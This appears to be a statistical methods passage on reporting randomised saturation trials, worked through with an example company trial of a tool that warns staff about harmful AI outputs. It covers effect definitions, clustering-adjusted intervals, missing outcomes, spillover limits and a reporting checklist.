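In the Honduras trial, 6,038 of 16,301 people were missing from the final survey. Oles and colleagues give the reasons (half had moved away) and report that losses did not differ between households assigned to visits and other households. That comparison does not show whether losses varied with a village's saturation.

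### Intention-to-treat results

> Giving everyone the tool lowered the share of staff who acted on a harmful output by 14 percentage points, from 20% to 6% (95% interval −21.8 to −6.2). Four people said a warning had delayed urgent work.

| Effect | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, 100% against 0% (primary) | 6 − 20 | −14 | −21.8 to −6.2 |
| Overall, 50% against 0% | 13 − 20 | −7 | −15.7 to +1.7 |
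| Total, 50% against 0% | 10 − 20 | −10 | −19.3 to −0.7 |
| Spillover on the untreated, 50% against 0% | 16 − 20 | −4 | −14.3 to +6.3 |
| Direct, at 50% | 10 − 16 | −6 | −15.1 to +3.1 |

All five compare people by how the company assigned them, so "the ITT effect" could mean any of them. Baird and colleagues use "intention to treat" for the comparison between treated people and people in untreated clusters, which gives −10 here. A reader used to trials that randomise individuals would probably expect −6.

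For the global effect, the design effect is 1.45 and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{1.45\left(\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{200} + \frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{200}\right)} \approx 0.040,$$

or about 4.0 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives the interval of −21.8 to −6.2. Without the factor of 1.45, the standard error would be 3.3 points and the interval −20.4 to −7.6, which is 17% too narrow.

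The mistake changes little here, but it is common. Campbell and colleagues cite a review in which 19 of 40 medical trials ignored the clustering. They also suggest printing both versions so readers can see how much the clustering matters.

Ignoring the clustering makes the interval for the direct effect slightly too wide, at −15.3 to +3.3. Every 50% team has five people with the tool and five without it, so differences in how careful teams are largely cancel out.

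The correlation is itself an estimate:

> The observed intracluster correlation was 0.05 (95% interval about 0 to 0.10).

If the correlation were 0.10, the interval for the global effect would be −22.9 to −5.1. The interval would include zero only if the correlation exceeded about 0.41.

The intervals also rely on an approximation that improves with the number of teams. With 20 teams in each arm, using a t distribution barely changes the main result (−22.0 to −6.0), but the approximation may be poor in a smaller trial. *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (Liu, Shaikh and Zhong, 2026) develops tests that are valid with any number of clusters.

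Like the earlier test with "focal" people, their test for spillover redraws only part of the assignment. It compares untreated people and shuffles the saturation labels among whole clusters. Here, the company would take the five people without the tool in each 50% team and a random five from each 0% team, then shuffle the labels "0%" and "50%" among these 40 teams.

### Ten people without a recorded outcome

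> Ten people in the 100% teams asked for the tool to be removed, and removing it also deleted their activity logs. We counted an empty log as no harmful action. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Assumption about the ten people | Events in 100% teams | Global effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None acted on a harmful output (main analysis) | 12 of 200 | −14 | −21.8 to −6.2 |
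| Leave them out | 12 of 190 | −13.7 | −21.5 to −5.8 |
| Two did, the same rate as in 0% teams | 14 of 200 | −13 | −20.9 to −5.1 |
| All ten did | 22 of 200 | −9 | −17.5 to −0.5 |

A reader who saw only "12 of 200" would assume the company had observed all 200 people. The main analysis also rests on the assumption most favourable to the tool. People who ask for a warning tool to be removed may be the ones who ignore warnings, so their rate could well be higher than average.

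Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, explain that the label "intention-to-treat" doesn't specify how missing outcomes are handled. Some authors use it whenever they analyse people as assigned. Others also require an outcome for everyone, which may mean filling in missing ones. Under the stricter definition, an analysis that left out the ten people would not be intention-to-treat. Counting them as having no event would meet that definition, but it would assume ten outcomes that nobody observed.

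The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* warns that filling in missing outcomes prevents bias only under strong assumptions. When few outcomes are missing, it allows the main analysis to include only people with known outcomes, supported by analyses that make other assumptions. Only 5% of one arm was missing here, so −13.7 would have been a better headline figure than −14, though the difference is tiny.

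The last row, which assumes that all ten people acted on a harmful output, is the most worrying. Its interval still just excludes zero, so the tool probably helps, but the evidence is much weaker, with a p-value of about 0.04 instead of 0.0004. The company could reduce this uncertainty by asking the ten people's managers what happened or by checking backups of the logs.

### Limits

> We assumed that teams did not influence each other. In an exit survey, 14 of the 200 people in 0% teams said that someone on another team had told them about a warning. Even if this protected each of them as much as being in a 100% team, it would have lowered the rate in 0% teams by only about 1 point, and the true global effect would be about −15. Flagged work passed between teams would instead raise the rate in 0% teams, but our interval, corrected for this, would include zero only if the rise were more than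 6.2 points. Our estimates of the direct and spillover effects are too imprecise to show how much of the benefit comes from a person's own tool. We chose users at random, so the −7 does not describe a rollout that starts with senior staff. About 80 contractors work with these teams, and we did not measure their actions. Staff may start to ignore the warnings after twelve weeks.

Liu and colleagues point out that a test can reject "no spillover" for the wrong reason if teams influence each other or if it matters which members have the tool.

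The choice of which members get the tool can't distort the global effect, because it compares teams where everybody has the tool with teams where nobody does. This is another reason to make the global effect the primary estimand when the company is considering full deployment.

### The same trial in one paragraph

Someone in a hurry might have written this instead:

> We gave some of our staff a tool that warns about harmful AI outputs. Of those with the tool, 10% acted on a harmful output, compared with 16% of their colleagues without it. The tool reduces harmful actions by 6 percentage points.

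Both percentages are correct, but they come only from the 50% teams.

| What a reader could not learn | Answer in the full report |
|---|---|
| The rate if nobody has the tool | 20% |
| The effect of giving everyone the tool | −14 points |
| Whether colleagues without the tool benefit | Possibly: −4 points, interval −14.3 to +6.3 |
| The size of the comparison | 100 people with the tool and 100 without, in 20 teams |
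| The existence of the other teams | 400 people in 40 teams |
| The precision of the 6 points | Interval −15.1 to +3.1 |
| Whether this was the planned main result | No, it was secondary |
| How many people without the tool used it anyway | 2 of 100 |
| Missing outcomes | None in these teams, 10 in the 100% teams |

The short version could lead readers to underestimate or overestimate the tool. A company with 10,000 staff might apply the 6-point reduction to all of them and expect 600 fewer people to act on harmful outputs, when the trial's best estimate for full deployment is 1,400. A more careful reader who asked for the sample size would find that the interval includes zero, and might reject a tool that works. And if users had passed their flagged work to teammates, as in world B, the same last sentence could have described a tool with no overall benefit.

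### Checklist

"Required" in this table means that an existing guideline includes the item, although AI safety researchers don't have to follow that guideline. "Inferred" means that the item follows from the statistics of interference and no CONSORT checklist includes it. Of the 27 items, 17 are required and 10 are inferred. The "2025" numbers refer to the checklist by Hopewell and colleagues, and the "cluster" numbers refer to the extension by Campbell and colleagues, which still follows the 2010 numbering.

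| Item | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Title that identifies a randomised trial and any clusters | Required | 2025: 1a; cluster: 1a |
| Abstract with clusters and people per arm, results and interval | Required | 2025: 1b; cluster: 1b |
| Estimand sentence that names the saturations compared | Inferred | – |
| Registry, date and location of the analysis plan | Required | 2025: 2, 3 |
| Changes to the plan, and post hoc analyses | Required | 2025: 10, 21d |
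| Unit of randomisation, and reason for any clustering | Required | 2025: 9; cluster: 2a, 3a |
| Routes by which one unit could affect another | Inferred | – |
| Rule for who can affect whom, with its data source and code | Inferred | – |
| Assigned and true saturations, and clusters at each | Inferred | – |
| Treatment in enough detail to repeat it, including model version | Required | 2025: 13 |
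| Sample size calculation, with the assumed correlation | Required | 2025: 16a; cluster: 7a |
| Whether people consented before or after the assignment | Required | Cluster: 10c |
| Flow of clusters and people, with reasons for losses | Required | 2025: 22; cluster: 13 |
| Controls who obtained the treatment | Required | 2025: 24b |
| People at each exposure level, including unknown exposure | Inferred | – |
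| People within reach of the treatment who never enrolled | Inferred | – |
| Who is in each analysis, and in which arm | Required | 2025: 21b |
| Missing outcomes, the reasons and the method of handling them | Required | 2025: 21c, 26 |
| Effect with an interval that allows for clustering | Required | 2025: 26; cluster: 12a |
| Observed intracluster correlation | Required | Cluster: 17a |
| Spillover estimate with its interval, or a statement that the trial could not estimate it | Inferred | – |
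| Contact between arms or clusters, and the method of detecting it | Inferred | – |
| Files, services and quotas that units shared, with isolation checks | Inferred | – |
| Amount of unmeasured spillover that would change the conclusion | Inferred | – |
| Harms and unintended events in each arm | Required | 2025: 27 |
| Order, dates and carryover, if clusters change condition | Required | Stepped-wedge and crossover extensions |
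| Limits, and whom the result describes | Required | 2025: 30; cluster: 21 |
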